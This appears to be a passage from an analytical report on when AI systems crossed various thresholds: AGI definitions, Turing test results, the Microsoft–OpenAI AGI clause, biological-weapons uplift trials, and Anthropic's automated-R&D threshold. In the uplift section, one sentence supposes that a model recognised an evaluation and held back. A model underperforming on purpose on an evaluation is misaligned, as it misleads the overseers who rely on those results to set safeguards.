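The most fundamental criticism came from the philosopher Tim Maudlin, who objected to inferring intelligence from output. A machine that looked up its replies in a table covering every possible conversation would converse perfectly and understand nothing. The table could never exist, since even a vocabulary of 1,000 words allows 10³⁰⁰ sequences of 100 words, and the visible universe has only about 10⁸⁰ atoms. But Maudlin's point is about the concept of intelligence. If an unintelligent system could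 in principle produce the right behaviour, then behaviour alone cannot define intelligence.

Maudlin accepts inference to the best explanation but thinks it should use all the evidence, including how a system came about. People who know that a shop sells wax fruit are right not to judge its fruit by a quick look. Similarly, knowing that engineers built a model to reproduce human text weakens the inference from fluent text to intelligence.

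This defeats any definition of intelligence by behaviour alone, but it weakens the comment's actual argument less. The rival explanation must also account for the evidence, and stored answers cannot explain the new proofs of 2026. Maudlin would still reject the argument, because he told another reader that no level of performance would be enough by itself. Someone who holds this view can never use test results to date the arrival of AGI.

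*Turing cycles (2026)* raises the smaller objection that the comment slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI". Someone could agree that models have a general kind of intelligence and still doubt that they can do nearly everything a person can.

### Where the two sides disagree about facts

*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, by Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, expands on a short reply they published in *Nature*. They argue that AGI originally meant robust, flexible competence across many environments, including unfamiliar ones, and that Chen and colleagues replaced this with good performance on tests. Companies train models for those tests, and the models then do worse in real settings that differ only slightly from them.

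They also argue that similar behaviour can come from different processes. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs that contained people, including ones they had never seen, but nobody concludes that the pigeons could reason about people. In a more recent study, language models often rated the reliability of news sources much as human evaluators did. But when there was little evidence, the humans tended to lower their confidence or withhold judgment, while the models still gave confident ratings.

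The news study is good evidence of a weakness, but it doesn't show that researchers must look beyond behaviour, because it found the difference by observing behaviour in harder cases. A broader test would have revealed the weakness, and a model that learned to hold back when it had little evidence would pass that test.

Much of the dispute would survive even if both sides agreed on every test result.

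| Point at issue | Chen and colleagues | Quattrociocchi and colleagues | What could settle it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent goals | Models lack them and don't need them | Models lack them and so fall short | A choice of definition |
| New problems | Models solve them at expert level | Models recombine known methods and fail when conditions change | Tests on new problems |
| Confident errors | People make them too | They show that models don't weigh evidence as people do | Error rates, plus a decision about how many to allow |
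| Inner workings | Behaviour is enough, as it is with people | The same behaviour can have different causes | A theory of what intelligence is |

In their reply, Quattrociocchi and colleagues dismissed AI's early proofs of open problems as rapid recombination of existing techniques, and noted that some of those problems had stayed open because few people had tried them. The second point does not apply to AI's later proofs for the Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes problem, which many mathematicians had tried to solve. Those proofs may still combine known techniques, but so does a great deal of human mathematics.

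Their point that models depend on people to set tasks and correct mistakes has held up better. At Google DeepMind in October 2026, most code changes still needed human help. AGI Society lists OpenAI's own results for GPT-6 Astra, including 97.6% on the hardest tier of a mathematics benchmark, 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, and 41.4% on AutomationBench. A person with that mathematical ability probably wouldn't have so much trouble with routine computer work.

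The economic evidence in the reply is weaker. The reply cites an estimate by the economist Daron Acemoglu that AI will raise productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. This is a forecast, and it depends on how quickly firms adopt AI as well as on what AI can do.

The appeal to the original meaning of AGI has a further problem. Quattrociocchi and colleagues cite a definition from 2007 by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which scores an agent π as follows:

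Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over all computable environments μ. V is the agent's expected reward in an environment, and K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. Simpler environments count for more, so one that takes ten extra bits to describe has 1/1,024 of the weight. Nobody can calculate K in general, and Chollet's formula has the same problem. Even if someone could, the result would be a degree of intelligence, and the definition has no score at which an agent becomes generally intelligent. Quattrociocchi and colleagues therefore need to add a cut-off before they can say current systems fall below it.

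### What passing the Turing test proves

In the test Alan Turing described in 1950, an interrogator exchanges text with a person and a machine and has to decide which is which. Turing predicted that in about fifty years an average interrogator would have no more than a 70% chance of choosing correctly after five minutes. Others later treated the corresponding 30% error rate as a pass mark, although Turing meant it as a forecast.

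In June 2014 the organisers of a competition in London announced that a chatbot called Eugene Goostman had passed the Turing test because it had convinced ten of 30 judges that it was human, just over the 30% threshold. *Ray Kurzweil and others say Turing test not passed* reports that the program pretended to be a 13-year-old writing in a second language, which helped explain its odd sentences and gaps in knowledge. The announcement was wrong if passing means that judges can't tell the machine from a person, since two-thirds of them could.

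Jones and Bergen (2025) ran a much better experiment, reported in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*. They registered their design in advance and repeated the experiment with two groups, students and paid online volunteers. Each interrogator spent five minutes exchanging messages with a person and an AI system at the same time, then chose the one that seemed human. If the AI system imitated a person perfectly, interrogators would choose it half the time.

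The prompt made a large difference. When Jones and Bergen told GPT-4.5 to adopt a humanlike persona, interrogators picked it as the human over the real person 73% of the time. Meta's LLaMa-3.1-405B reached 56% with the same prompt. According to UC San Diego's *AI Can Seem More Human Than Real Humans*, the figures fell to 36% for GPT-4.5 and 38% for LLaMa without the persona. Interrogators picked ELIZA, a rule-based chatbot from the 1960s, 23% of the time, and GPT-4o 21%.

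LLaMa's result is human parity in the sense that interrogators could not tell it apart from people. They could tell GPT-4.5 apart from people, but they mistook it for the human 73% of the time, so they would have been right 73% of the time if they had reversed all their answers.

When a model passed the Turing test depends on the pass mark and on how the model was prompted. GPT-4.5 passed the 30% mark even without a persona, but needed one to pass at 50%. ELIZA, a program that nobody considers intelligent, came within seven points of the 30% mark used in 2014, which shows how low that mark was. In an earlier experiment, reported in *People cannot distinguish GPT-4 from a human in a Turing test* (Jones, Rathi and colleagues, 2025), each participant spoke to only one partner. Participants took GPT-4 for a human 54% of the time, but took real people for human more often.

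The persona prompt is legitimate if the aim is to find out what the model can do, but it also supplied part of the solution. Benjamin Bergen (not the Leon Bergen of the *Nature* comment) remarked that the models could appear human but might be less able to work out what that would take. They succeeded partly by making mistakes as people do, and he now thinks the test increasingly measures "humanlikeness". *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), the version published in a leading journal, also questions how well the test measures intelligence. In a replication with 15-minute conversations, interrogators chose the newer GPT-5 as the human 59.3% of the time.

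In 2002, Ray Kurzweil, an inventor and futurist, and Mitch Kapor, a software entrepreneur, agreed on a stricter test. Kurzweil bet Kapor that a computer would pass the Turing test by the end of 2029. The stake is $20,000, according to *How hard should the Turing test be? (2014)*. *A Wager on the Turing Test (2002)* sets out the rules.

| | Goostman, 2014 | Jones and Bergen, 2025 | Kurzweil–Kapor bet |
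|---|---|---|---|
| Length of a conversation | 5 minutes | 5 minutes | 2 hours |
| Judges | 30 | Students and online volunteers | Three, chosen by a committee |
| To pass, the machine must | Convince more than 30% of judges | Seem human at least as often as the real person | Convince two of three judges and rank level with or above two of three people |

Goostman did not settle the bet, as the Daily Dot explained at the time, and neither did GPT-4.5. In two hours, a judge can teach the candidate a game, return to an earlier remark or test whether a life story is consistent.

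The result under the strict rules still depends a good deal on luck, because there are only three judges. If each judge independently takes the machine for a human with probability p, the chance that at least two do so is 3p² − 2p³. A machine that convinces a judge only 36% of the time would convince at least two in about 30% of trials, while one that succeeds 73% of the time would fail to do so in 18%. The ranking is also uncertain, since a machine that seemed exactly as human as the three people would finish in the top two only about half the time, or somewhat more often once ties are counted in its favour.

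Forecasters on the site Metaculus expect Kurzweil to win his bet. In October 2025, they gave an AI system an 85% chance of passing the Turing test under the bet's rules in time (Barnett, 2020, *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test*). Their estimate for another question, *When will an AI first pass a long, informed, adversarial Turing test?* (Metaculus, 2022), was May 2029.

As evidence about AGI, the five-minute results support only the lowest of the comment's three tiers. Quattrociocchi and colleagues are right that people can game the test, although their example, Goostman, passed a far easier version. Chen and colleagues could drop the Turing test from their argument, because most of their case rests on expert-level work.

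### Attempts to fix the criterion

Researchers at Google DeepMind proposed a scale instead of a single threshold. *Position: Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI (2023)* rates separately how well a system performs and how wide a range of tasks it covers. General systems can be emerging, competent, expert, virtuoso or superhuman. Emerging means roughly as good as an unskilled person, and competent means at least as good as the median skilled adult. The paper rated the chatbots of 2023 as emerging AGI and found no competent AGI. On this scale, Agüera y Arcas and Marcus could both have been right that year, since Agüera y Arcas had the emerging level in mind and Marcus a higher one.

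In October 2025 Dan Hendrycks and 32 co-authors defined AGI as matching the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. They took ten broad abilities from a psychological theory of human intelligence and weighted each at 10%. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. GPT-5 received full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but zero for storing new long-term memories.

This scoring method is precise enough to show whether a system falls short of AGI, and where. But the equal weights are a choice, and a model with perfect marks for everything except memory storage would score 90% and still not be AGI. A person with severe amnesia would lose the same ten points, and few would say that person lacked general intelligence. The total is also for a model released in August 2025, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

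Metaculus asks forecasters when a "weakly general" AI system will appear, and defines it by four tests that a single system has to pass:

- a Turing test of the kind that would have won the silver Loebner Prize, an annual contest for chatbots
- at least 90% on a robust version of the Winograd challenge
- a mathematics score at the 75th percentile on the SAT, the American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with few past papers in its training data
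- exploring all 24 rooms of the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play

The date for a set of requirements like this is the date the last one is met. Language models probably reached the Winograd and SAT marks years ago. Five-minute conversations do not settle the Turing test component, and the results on ARC-AGI-3 make it plausible that a model could succeed at an Atari game but do not demonstrate it. The requirement that one system do everything matters most, because specialised programs explored *Montezuma's Revenge* long before language models could play games. A forecaster can therefore believe that the ability exists while the question remains open until somebody runs the tests.

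Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher, proposed a less rigid set of requirements. They listed ten very different tasks and counted success at any eight as strong evidence of generality, so a system could still meet the threshold if it failed one obscure task.

Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, sets out what a definition of artificial general intelligence must specify before people can use it to settle a public dispute. The definition needs a test that a system could fail and a range of domains that nobody can adjust after seeing the results. It must state whether the system has to set its own goals, and who or what it is compared with. It also needs a rule for revisions, so that later changes do not alter earlier verdicts. Separately, readers should know who wrote the definition, who certifies success and who profits from it.

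The comment in *Nature* is clear on one of these points, stating that independent goals are not required, but it is vaguer on the others. It doesn't specify which tasks make up "almost all cognitive tasks" or which human "a human" refers to, and it relies on an accumulating body of evidence with no point at which a system would fail. This doesn't make the conclusion false, but it leaves critics with nothing definite to check.

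Aguilera Briones tested the claim that current systems are AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult at many cognitive tasks. The claim held only under definitions based on task performance. It did not hold under the DeepMind levels, the psychological scoring or Chollet's definition, and it could not be judged under definitions based on economic value without data on how much work AI had replaced. The verdicts are provisional because the evidence dates from 2024 and 2025 and one person chose and scored the definitions. They still show that the answer depends on the definition, since the evidence was the same each time.

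### The clause between Microsoft and OpenAI

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019 and obtained rights only to its pre-AGI technology, so a great deal of money depended on how AGI was defined. Willison (2026) traces what followed in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. OpenAI's charter defined AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but did not list that work or provide a way to measure it. HotHardware's *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models* explains that, under the early arrangement, Microsoft could have lost access as soon as OpenAI declared that it had achieved AGI.

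A 2023 agreement, which The Information reported in December 2024, defined AGI as the point when OpenAI had systems able to generate the maximum profits due to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Profits are easier to measure than intelligence, although judging whether a system is able to generate them still requires a forecast. But profits also depend on prices and competitors, so a rival's cheaper product could have delayed AGI under this definition without any change in OpenAI's models.

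In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI. Under the terms described in Microsoft (2025), OpenAI would keep sharing revenue with Microsoft until the panel confirmed AGI. Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would last until that confirmation or until 2030, whichever came first, but its rights to models and products would last through 2032 regardless.

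OpenAI stood to gain from an early date and Microsoft from a late one, though Microsoft's stake of roughly 27% in OpenAI softened the conflict. A panel with no interest in the outcome was a sensible way to address this. However, the announcement did not say what standard the experts would apply, and the article in Scientific American asked how they were supposed to decide. They would have reached a different date under each of the definitions above.

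In February 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft stated that their contractual definition of AGI and the process for determining whether it had been achieved were unchanged. On 27 April they amended the agreement again. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a total cap, and that Microsoft's licence would run through 2032 but no longer be exclusive. Willison took this to be the end of the AGI clause. With fixed dates and a cap, both companies knew roughly what they would pay or receive without anyone having to decide whether AGI had been achieved.

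Just over four months later, at the launch of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". Siegler (2026) recounts in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that someone asked whether this was a formal declaration. Brockman replied that the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept". A few days later, Jensen Huang, head of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that AGI had arrived. AGI Society pointed out that neither man gave a definition or a test.

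Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, said he expected people to find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra cannot (Information Age, *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree*, 2026). OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently dismissed AGI as an "irrelevant marketing term". If OpenAI had formally made Brockman's claim while the October 2025 agreement was in force, the panel would have had to rule on it, and the revenue share would have depended on the ruling.

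## Biological-weapons help: thresholds declared because they could not be ruled out

In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each put stronger safeguards on a new model because they could no longer show that it was below a threshold for help with biological weapons. Neither company said that its model had crossed the threshold. It is therefore easy to date the companies' decisions but hard to say when either model crossed the threshold, if it did.

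### What the three companies' thresholds require

The system card for Claude Opus 4, the report Anthropic published with the model, defines a threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. A model reaches the threshold if it can "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to obtain and use such weapons. Anthropic measures that help against what people could achieve with the tools available in 2023.

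*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) compares this with the wording of two other companies' thresholds. OpenAI's "High" threshold requires "meaningful counterfactual assistance", relative to the tools of 2021, that enables novices to create known biological or chemical threats. Google DeepMind's threshold requires uplift to "low to medium resourced actors" that results in "additional expected harm at severe scale".

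All three definitions concern non-experts, but they could lead to different dates for the same model. The tools of 2023 included the first widely used chatbots, so a model may add less to them than to the tools of 2021. Google's definition also requires an estimate of harm, which depends on how many people would try and how often they would succeed. None of the definitions gives a number for "significantly", "meaningful" or "severe".

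Anthropic and OpenAI also have higher thresholds. In 2025, Anthropic's higher threshold concerned substantial help to moderately resourced state programmes, and the company tested for this separately, with experts instead of novices.

### Two precautionary decisions

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 under its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) Standard, which requires stronger protection against misuse and against theft of the model. Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* states that the company had "not yet determined" whether the model needed this standard. Its policy required ASL-3 if a model reached the capability threshold or if Anthropic had not established that the model was sufficiently far below it. The company said it might remove the protections if it later concluded that Opus 4 had not crossed the threshold. It released the smaller Claude Sonnet 4 at the same time under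 the ordinary standard because it had ruled out the need for ASL-3.

The safeguards were ready because Anthropic had started on them early. According to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), the company decided to prepare them when its newest model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, did not yet require them.

OpenAI made a similar decision in July about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and carry out long tasks. The *ChatGPT agent* system card says the company is treating the launch as "High" although it has no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. OpenAI reasoned that its previous models were already close to the threshold. Each improvement since then looked minor, but several together could cross the threshold without any single comparison showing it.

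OpenAI's evidence was mixed. The agent did no better than earlier models on one set of virology questions. On a test of laboratory troubleshooting, it scored higher than the other models but lower than the median expert. The testing organisation SecureBio gave it ten questions that required searching the literature. It answered four, while OpenAI's o3 averaged 1.5. Seven outside experts spent three to five hours each with the agent and thought it could significantly help some users, mainly those who already had laboratory experience.

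None of this compared people who had the agent with people who didn't. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) found that, of seven leading developers, only Anthropic had reported such a trial by July 2025.

When OpenAI released its next main model that summer, it used almost the same words in *GPT-5* to report a "High" designation without definitive evidence. In November, Google judged that Gemini 3 Pro had not reached the company's threshold. This does not show that Google's model was less capable, because the two companies' definitions and tests differ.

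### What a failed rule-out dates

Anthropic sorts its tests into two kinds. Any model with the dangerous ability should pass a rule-out test, so failing it is evidence that the model is safe. A rule-in test is meant to show that a model has crossed the threshold, and Anthropic says these are much harder to run because they typically need trials with people. In one pair of automated tests, a score below 50% rules the threshold out, a score above 80% counts towards ruling it in, and a score in between means more testing is needed.

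Anthropic's policy requires the developer to prove safety, so a model at 65%, which has been shown to be neither safe nor dangerous, gets safeguards. It would go without them if someone had to prove danger first. Anthropic's rule suits a threshold where a missed crossing could kill many people, while a false alarm costs money and makes the model wrongly refuse some questions.

But the date on which a developer loses confidence depends on its tests as well as its model. Opus 4 beat the average expert on SecureBio's virology test, but so had Sonnet 3.7, and Anthropic considered the test saturated. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?* found that most public multiple-choice tests in this field had saturated quickly. When a company runs out of hard tests, it can no longer rule out a threshold, even if its newest model is hardly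 more dangerous than the last. It may be able to do so again if it writes a harder test.

May 2025 is therefore when Anthropic could no longer rule out that its newest model had crossed the threshold. Opus 4 may have crossed it, an earlier model may have crossed it unnoticed, or a later model may have been the first to cross it.

### The novice trial

The most direct evidence about Opus 4 came from a controlled trial with groups of eight to ten people. They had up to two days to write a plan for a hypothetical attacker, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. One group had only basic internet resources, while the others also had a Claude model without its safeguards.

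| Group | Average score | Ratio to control group |
|---|---|---|
| Internet only | 25% ± 13% | – |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 42% ± 11% | 1.70 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 63% ± 13% | 2.53 |

Anthropic had judged that a ratio of 2.8 or less would keep risk acceptable and that 5 or more would add significant risk. Opus 4's ratio was below 2.8, but Anthropic considered it too close to that limit to rule the threshold out, which is reasonable given how small the groups were. Every participant's plan contained critical failures.

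The uncertainty in the ratio depends on both averages. If m₁ and m₀ are the averages with and without the model, and s₁ and s₀ their standard errors, the relative standard error of the ratio is roughly

r = √((s₁/m₁)² + (s₀/m₀)²)

and the 95% range runs from the ratio divided by e^(1.96r) to the ratio multiplied by it. The ± figures could be any of three common measures of spread, so the table below gives the range for each, assuming nine people per group.

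| If ± is | Range for Sonnet 4 | Range for Opus 4 |
|---|---|---|
| The standard deviation between participants | 1.2–2.5 | 1.8–3.6 |
| The 95% range of the average | 0.9–3.0 | 1.4–4.4 |
| The standard error of the average | 0.5–5.3 | 0.8–7.6 |

Opus 4's range includes 2.8 in every row, so the trial cannot show whether it was above or below that line. Sonnet 4's range stays below 2.8 only in the first row. The trial may well show that Opus 4 helped people more than Sonnet 4 did, but that would not establish that Sonnet 4 was below the line and Opus 4 above it.

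A single participant could have changed the result. If one of the nine people in the control group had scored 22.5 points lower, the control average would have fallen to 22.5% and Opus 4's ratio would have been exactly 2.8. Even on the most favourable reading of the ± figures, Anthropic would have needed about 117 people per group for a ratio of 2.53 to be reliably below 2.8.

At the upper level, a ratio of 5 would require a score of 125%, because the control average was 25%. The trial could fail to rule out that a model had reached this level, but it could hardly have shown by that ratio that one had.

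Anthropic also weighed other evidence in making its decision, and that evidence was mixed. Deloitte's experts found substantially increased risk in parts of the process. But on a set of 33 knowledge questions, Opus 4 beat experts on 17, one fewer than Sonnet 3.7 and far short of the 27 that would have caused concern.

### Why other accounts give 1.82 and 1.97

Anterola and colleagues give an uplift of 1.82 for Opus 4 and 1.97 for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. These figures are correct, but they come from a different trial, in which experts with doctorates did a harder written task related to the higher threshold. The paper lists 1.82 beside Anthropic's failure to rule out the lower threshold, for which the relevant figure is 2.53.

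Before the expert trial, Anthropic registered two signals, a ratio above 2 or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures out of 18, and called both highly conservative. Each model had its own control group, whose average score can be calculated from the published ratio.

| Model | Time allowed | Average score | Implied control average | Ratio | Critical failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | Not given | 40.3% | 30.5% | 1.32 | 9.57 |
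| Claude Opus 4 | 2 days | 49.8% | 27.4% | 1.82 | 8.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 days | 66.8% | 33.9% | 1.97 | 5.8 |

Opus 4.5 came very close to the first signal. Its ratio would have been 2 if its control group had averaged 33.4% instead of 33.9%. Anterola and colleagues note that Anthropic published these ratios without confidence intervals, so nobody can tell whether 1.97 differs reliably from 1.82, let alone from 2.

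The next round made the order of the models less certain. In February 2026 Anthropic reported an average of 52% for users of Claude Opus 4.6, who had three days, and revised Opus 4.5's score down to 61%. If the control average did not change, the revision would reduce Opus 4.5's ratio to 1.80, slightly below Opus 4's. Anthropic called Opus 4.6 its strongest biology model to date, yet its users scored lower than Opus 4.5's. Anterola and colleagues suggest that this could be noise, or that the newer model recognised the trial and held back.

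Anthropic also lowered the signal for critical failures from 4.5 to 1.8, after consulting experts about what stops a written plan from working in practice. No model had met the old level, so the change didn't reverse any earlier verdict. But according to *RSP Evaluations*, a summary of the system card for Claude Mythos Preview, people using that model averaged 4.3 critical failures in April 2026. If the number of possible failures was still 18, Mythos Preview met the signal used until February 2026 but missed the new one.

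In a separate trial of creative work, 20 biologists with doctorates worked for up to 20 hours. Those with a model scored about twice as high as those without, but scores with Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 did not differ significantly. A trial of this size can detect a doubling, but not the much smaller difference between two successive models.

### Trials that found little or no uplift

In a 2023 RAND experiment, teams with language models produced attack plans that were not significantly more viable than those of teams with only the internet. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) argues that models had improved substantially since then and that Anthropic's own trials showed clearer warning signs. That is plausible, but the lack of a significant difference in the RAND experiment does not prove that the earlier models gave no help.

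Anthropic's own laboratory pilot in 2024 also found no uplift. It had only eight participants and used basic procedures, and the people without Claude did surprisingly well. Anthropic took this as a hint that hands-on skill may be less of a barrier than many experts believe, though such a small sample is weak evidence.

Two outside trials published in February 2026 had more participants and different results. In mid-2025, the research organisation Active Site had 153 novices attempt a series of laboratory tasks. Of those with language models, 5.2% completed the whole series, compared with 6.6% of those with only the internet. For a typical single task, the estimated improvement was 1.4-fold, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. Researchers from Scale AI and SecureBio tested novices on computer-based biology questions, and those with language models were about four times as accurate as those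 without.

The results are compatible if models help people much more with answering questions than with laboratory work. This matters for the 2025 decisions because Anthropic's thresholds concern what people can actually do, while its main trial graded written plans. Active Site's trial is the better test of practical ability, but so few people finished the series that it does not rule out a considerable effect.

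### Safeguards without a date

The two companies' wording has made the historical record hard to interpret. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* described the announcement as being about Opus 4 "reaching ASL-3", although it also reported that Anthropic had not determined whether the model needed ASL-3 protections. A reader of the article's EA Forum version asked how reaching the level differed from being treated as if the model had reached it. By July 2026, fourteen months after Anthropic said it did not know, Anterola and colleagues were listing the threshold as "crossed (precautionary)" for Opus 4 in a table of crossings.

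The companies can reply that they were deciding how to release a product, not setting a date for historians. Fortune's *OpenAI ChatGPT agent could aid dangerous bioweapon development* (2025) quotes OpenAI's Boaz Barak, who wrote on social media that releasing the agent without such safeguards would have been "deeply irresponsible", even though nobody could say for sure that it would enable a novice to cause severe harm. NTI's *Risky Business* praised OpenAI for acting before it had definitive evidence. Anthropic said that acting early let it test and improve its protections before it needed them.

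This is a good defence of the safeguards, but it doesn't explain why the record has to be so thin. A company can apply safeguards as a precaution and still publish its best estimate of the probability that the model has crossed the threshold, along with the confidence intervals for its trials. Forecasters and historians could use that estimate, and publishing it would not delay the safeguards.

### What later models showed about 2025

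Later tests strengthened the case that Anthropic's models were near or above the lower threshold, but did not settle the question for Opus 4. On the two automated tests with the 80% rule-in line, Opus 4 scored 83% and 72%. By November 2025, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 each scored above 80% on both tests. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 met or crossed the company's levels on all but one of the ASL-3 tests.

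Anthropic did not repeat the novice trial on Opus 4.6. Its February 2026 risk report says the company now applies ASL-3 automatically to any model that is at least about as capable as Opus 4, and reserves the expensive trials for weaker models that might not need the safeguards. This saves money and makes sense for safety, but the company no longer collects the evidence that would date the crossing. The report still refers to "significant uncertainty" about the risk that Opus 4 and its successors pose.

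Anterola and colleagues quote the system card for Claude Opus 4.7, which states that "it is hard to be confident" whether a model passes the lower threshold. *CB Threat Models*, a summary of Anthropic's assessment of Mythos Preview, describes the threshold as "likely crossed" by that model. By the time of these assessments, in April 2026, Anthropic had reworded the threshold to cover only chemical and biological weapons with serious potential for catastrophic damage, so even a firm verdict would not have applied directly to the 2025 version.

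The same difficulty now also arises at the higher threshold. In *Claude Opus 4.6*, thezvi agreed with Anthropic's decision to keep that model at ASL-3 but thought the process behind such decisions was breaking down. MCNAIR's *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* objects that Anthropic's case for ruling out the higher threshold may rest on fewer than ten experts, only three of whom assessed help with chemical weapons.

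Declaring that a model needed safeguards also did not guarantee that they were running. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters were missing from contractors' traffic for eleven months, a lapse Anthropic disclosed in August 2026. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) includes biological misuse among the activity the company had disrupted since December 2025. Such cases show that some people try to misuse the models, but measuring uplift would require knowing how far those people would have got without the models.

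## AI-accelerated AI research: when did Anthropic cross its threshold?

On 10 November 2026 Anthropic told prospective investors that it had met the threshold in its safety framework for AI that speeds up AI research. A day earlier, it had written in the system card for its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, that it did not think that model had met the threshold. METR, whose staff had spent eleven weeks at the company, thought Anthropic might have crossed it by mid-July. All three judgments could be right, because the threshold concerns how fast a company's models improve, which no test of a single model can show. Anthropic can also meet the threshold by expecting a speed-up that has not happened yet.

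### What has to double

Anthropic calls its safety framework the Responsible Scaling Policy. The version in force since July 2026 gives two ways to meet the threshold for automated research and development (R&D), as Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*. The first is to build a model that could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. Anthropic wrote that Mythos 5.2 does not seem close to that. The second, which caused the dispute, requires Anthropic to "observe or expect" its models' capabilities to improve as much in one year as they would in "two years at baseline".

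The doubling also has to meet some conditions:

- Anthropic compares the rate with two baselines, which are the rate it would expect without significant contributions from AI and the fastest extended progress it has observed without them.
- Automation of research or engineering must plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, as opposed to more staff or computing power.
- Continuing the trend must seem likely to produce even greater acceleration.

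The words "plausibly" and "likely" set a low standard of proof. Anthropic can meet its threshold without showing that AI caused the doubling, or even that the doubling has occurred. That suits a rule meant to give early warning, but it also means careful people can look at the same figures and disagree about whether the company has met the threshold.

The rule replaced one in earlier versions of the policy, under which a model reached the threshold if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher who worked remotely for Anthropic. The company could in principle have tested that by giving a model a junior researcher's assignments for a few months. But the old rule could have missed AI that greatly sped up development by making every researcher several times faster without being able to replace any of them. It could also have caused a false alarm if a model did a junior researcher's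 whole job while the company's progress still depended mainly on computing power.

### Why doubling researchers' output is not enough

The policy notes that doubling the rate of progress "is not the same idea" as doubling researchers' productivity. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how large the difference is. A developer improves its models by training them with more computing power and by finding better algorithms, which get more out of the same computing. Suppose algorithms normally supply a fraction a of the progress, and AI makes algorithmic progress x times as fast without changing how quickly computing power grows. Overall progress then speeds up by a factor of

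ax + (1 − a)

Doubling overall progress requires an x of 3 if algorithms supply half of that progress, or 2.5 if they supply two-thirds. These values match the range of 2.5 to 3 that Cotra considers reasonable.

Finding better algorithms takes computing power as well as people, because researchers have to run experiments. If the two matter equally, a standard economic formula makes the speed-up in algorithmic progress the square root of the speed-up in researchers' work. Researchers would therefore have to work nine times as fast to triple the pace of algorithmic progress.

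Estimates of how much faster Anthropic's researchers work vary. Kwa estimated a factor of 2.83 by taking the square root of the eightfold rise in code output reported in Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, assuming that coding used to take half of a researcher's time. Staff reported a fourfold productivity gain from the Mythos model, and Cotra mentions informal reports of a roughly twelvefold gain with internal models. The table applies both steps of the argument to these figures.

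| Speed-up of researchers' work | Speed-up of progress if algorithms supply half | Speed-up of progress if algorithms supply two-thirds |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.21 | 1.28 |
| 2.83 (from code output) | 1.34 | 1.45 |
| 4 (staff reports for Mythos) | 1.50 | 1.67 |
| 9 | 2.00 | 2.33 |
| 12 (later informal reports) | 2.23 | 2.64 |

A company whose researchers are twice as productive would improve its models only 21–28% faster. This gain applies only at the start, because faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Cotra guesses that after several months of acceleration, researchers would have to do everything, including thinking and reading, about ten times as fast to keep progress at double the old rate. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, because ten people don't do ten times as much valuable work in an hour as one person.

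The estimates of researchers' speed are too weak to date a crossing. Kwa's assumptions are a personal view that others at METR dispute. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* casts doubt on the fourfold figure and suggests correcting such estimates for low-value tasks that people would have skipped without AI. In METR's 2025 trial, programmers believed AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, which is another reason for caution about the twelvefold reports. The square-root formula is also only a convenient assumption. If experiments limit progress more than people do, even a twelvefold speed-up of researchers might not double the rate of progress.

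### The February and August risk reports

Anthropic publishes risk reports that assess how likely its models are to contribute to a catastrophe. In February 2026 it concluded that the risk from automated research by Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, was very low. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that Anthropic relied heavily on evidence outsiders could not see, including internal tests of research ability, monitoring for signs of acceleration and a survey of staff who used the model.

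In May METR agreed with the conclusion but found the report's evidence for it inadequate. The survey had too few respondents and answer options, and METR's earlier research had shown how hard it is to get accurate answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as negative. Based on the report alone, METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests of Opus 4.6 and the lack of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

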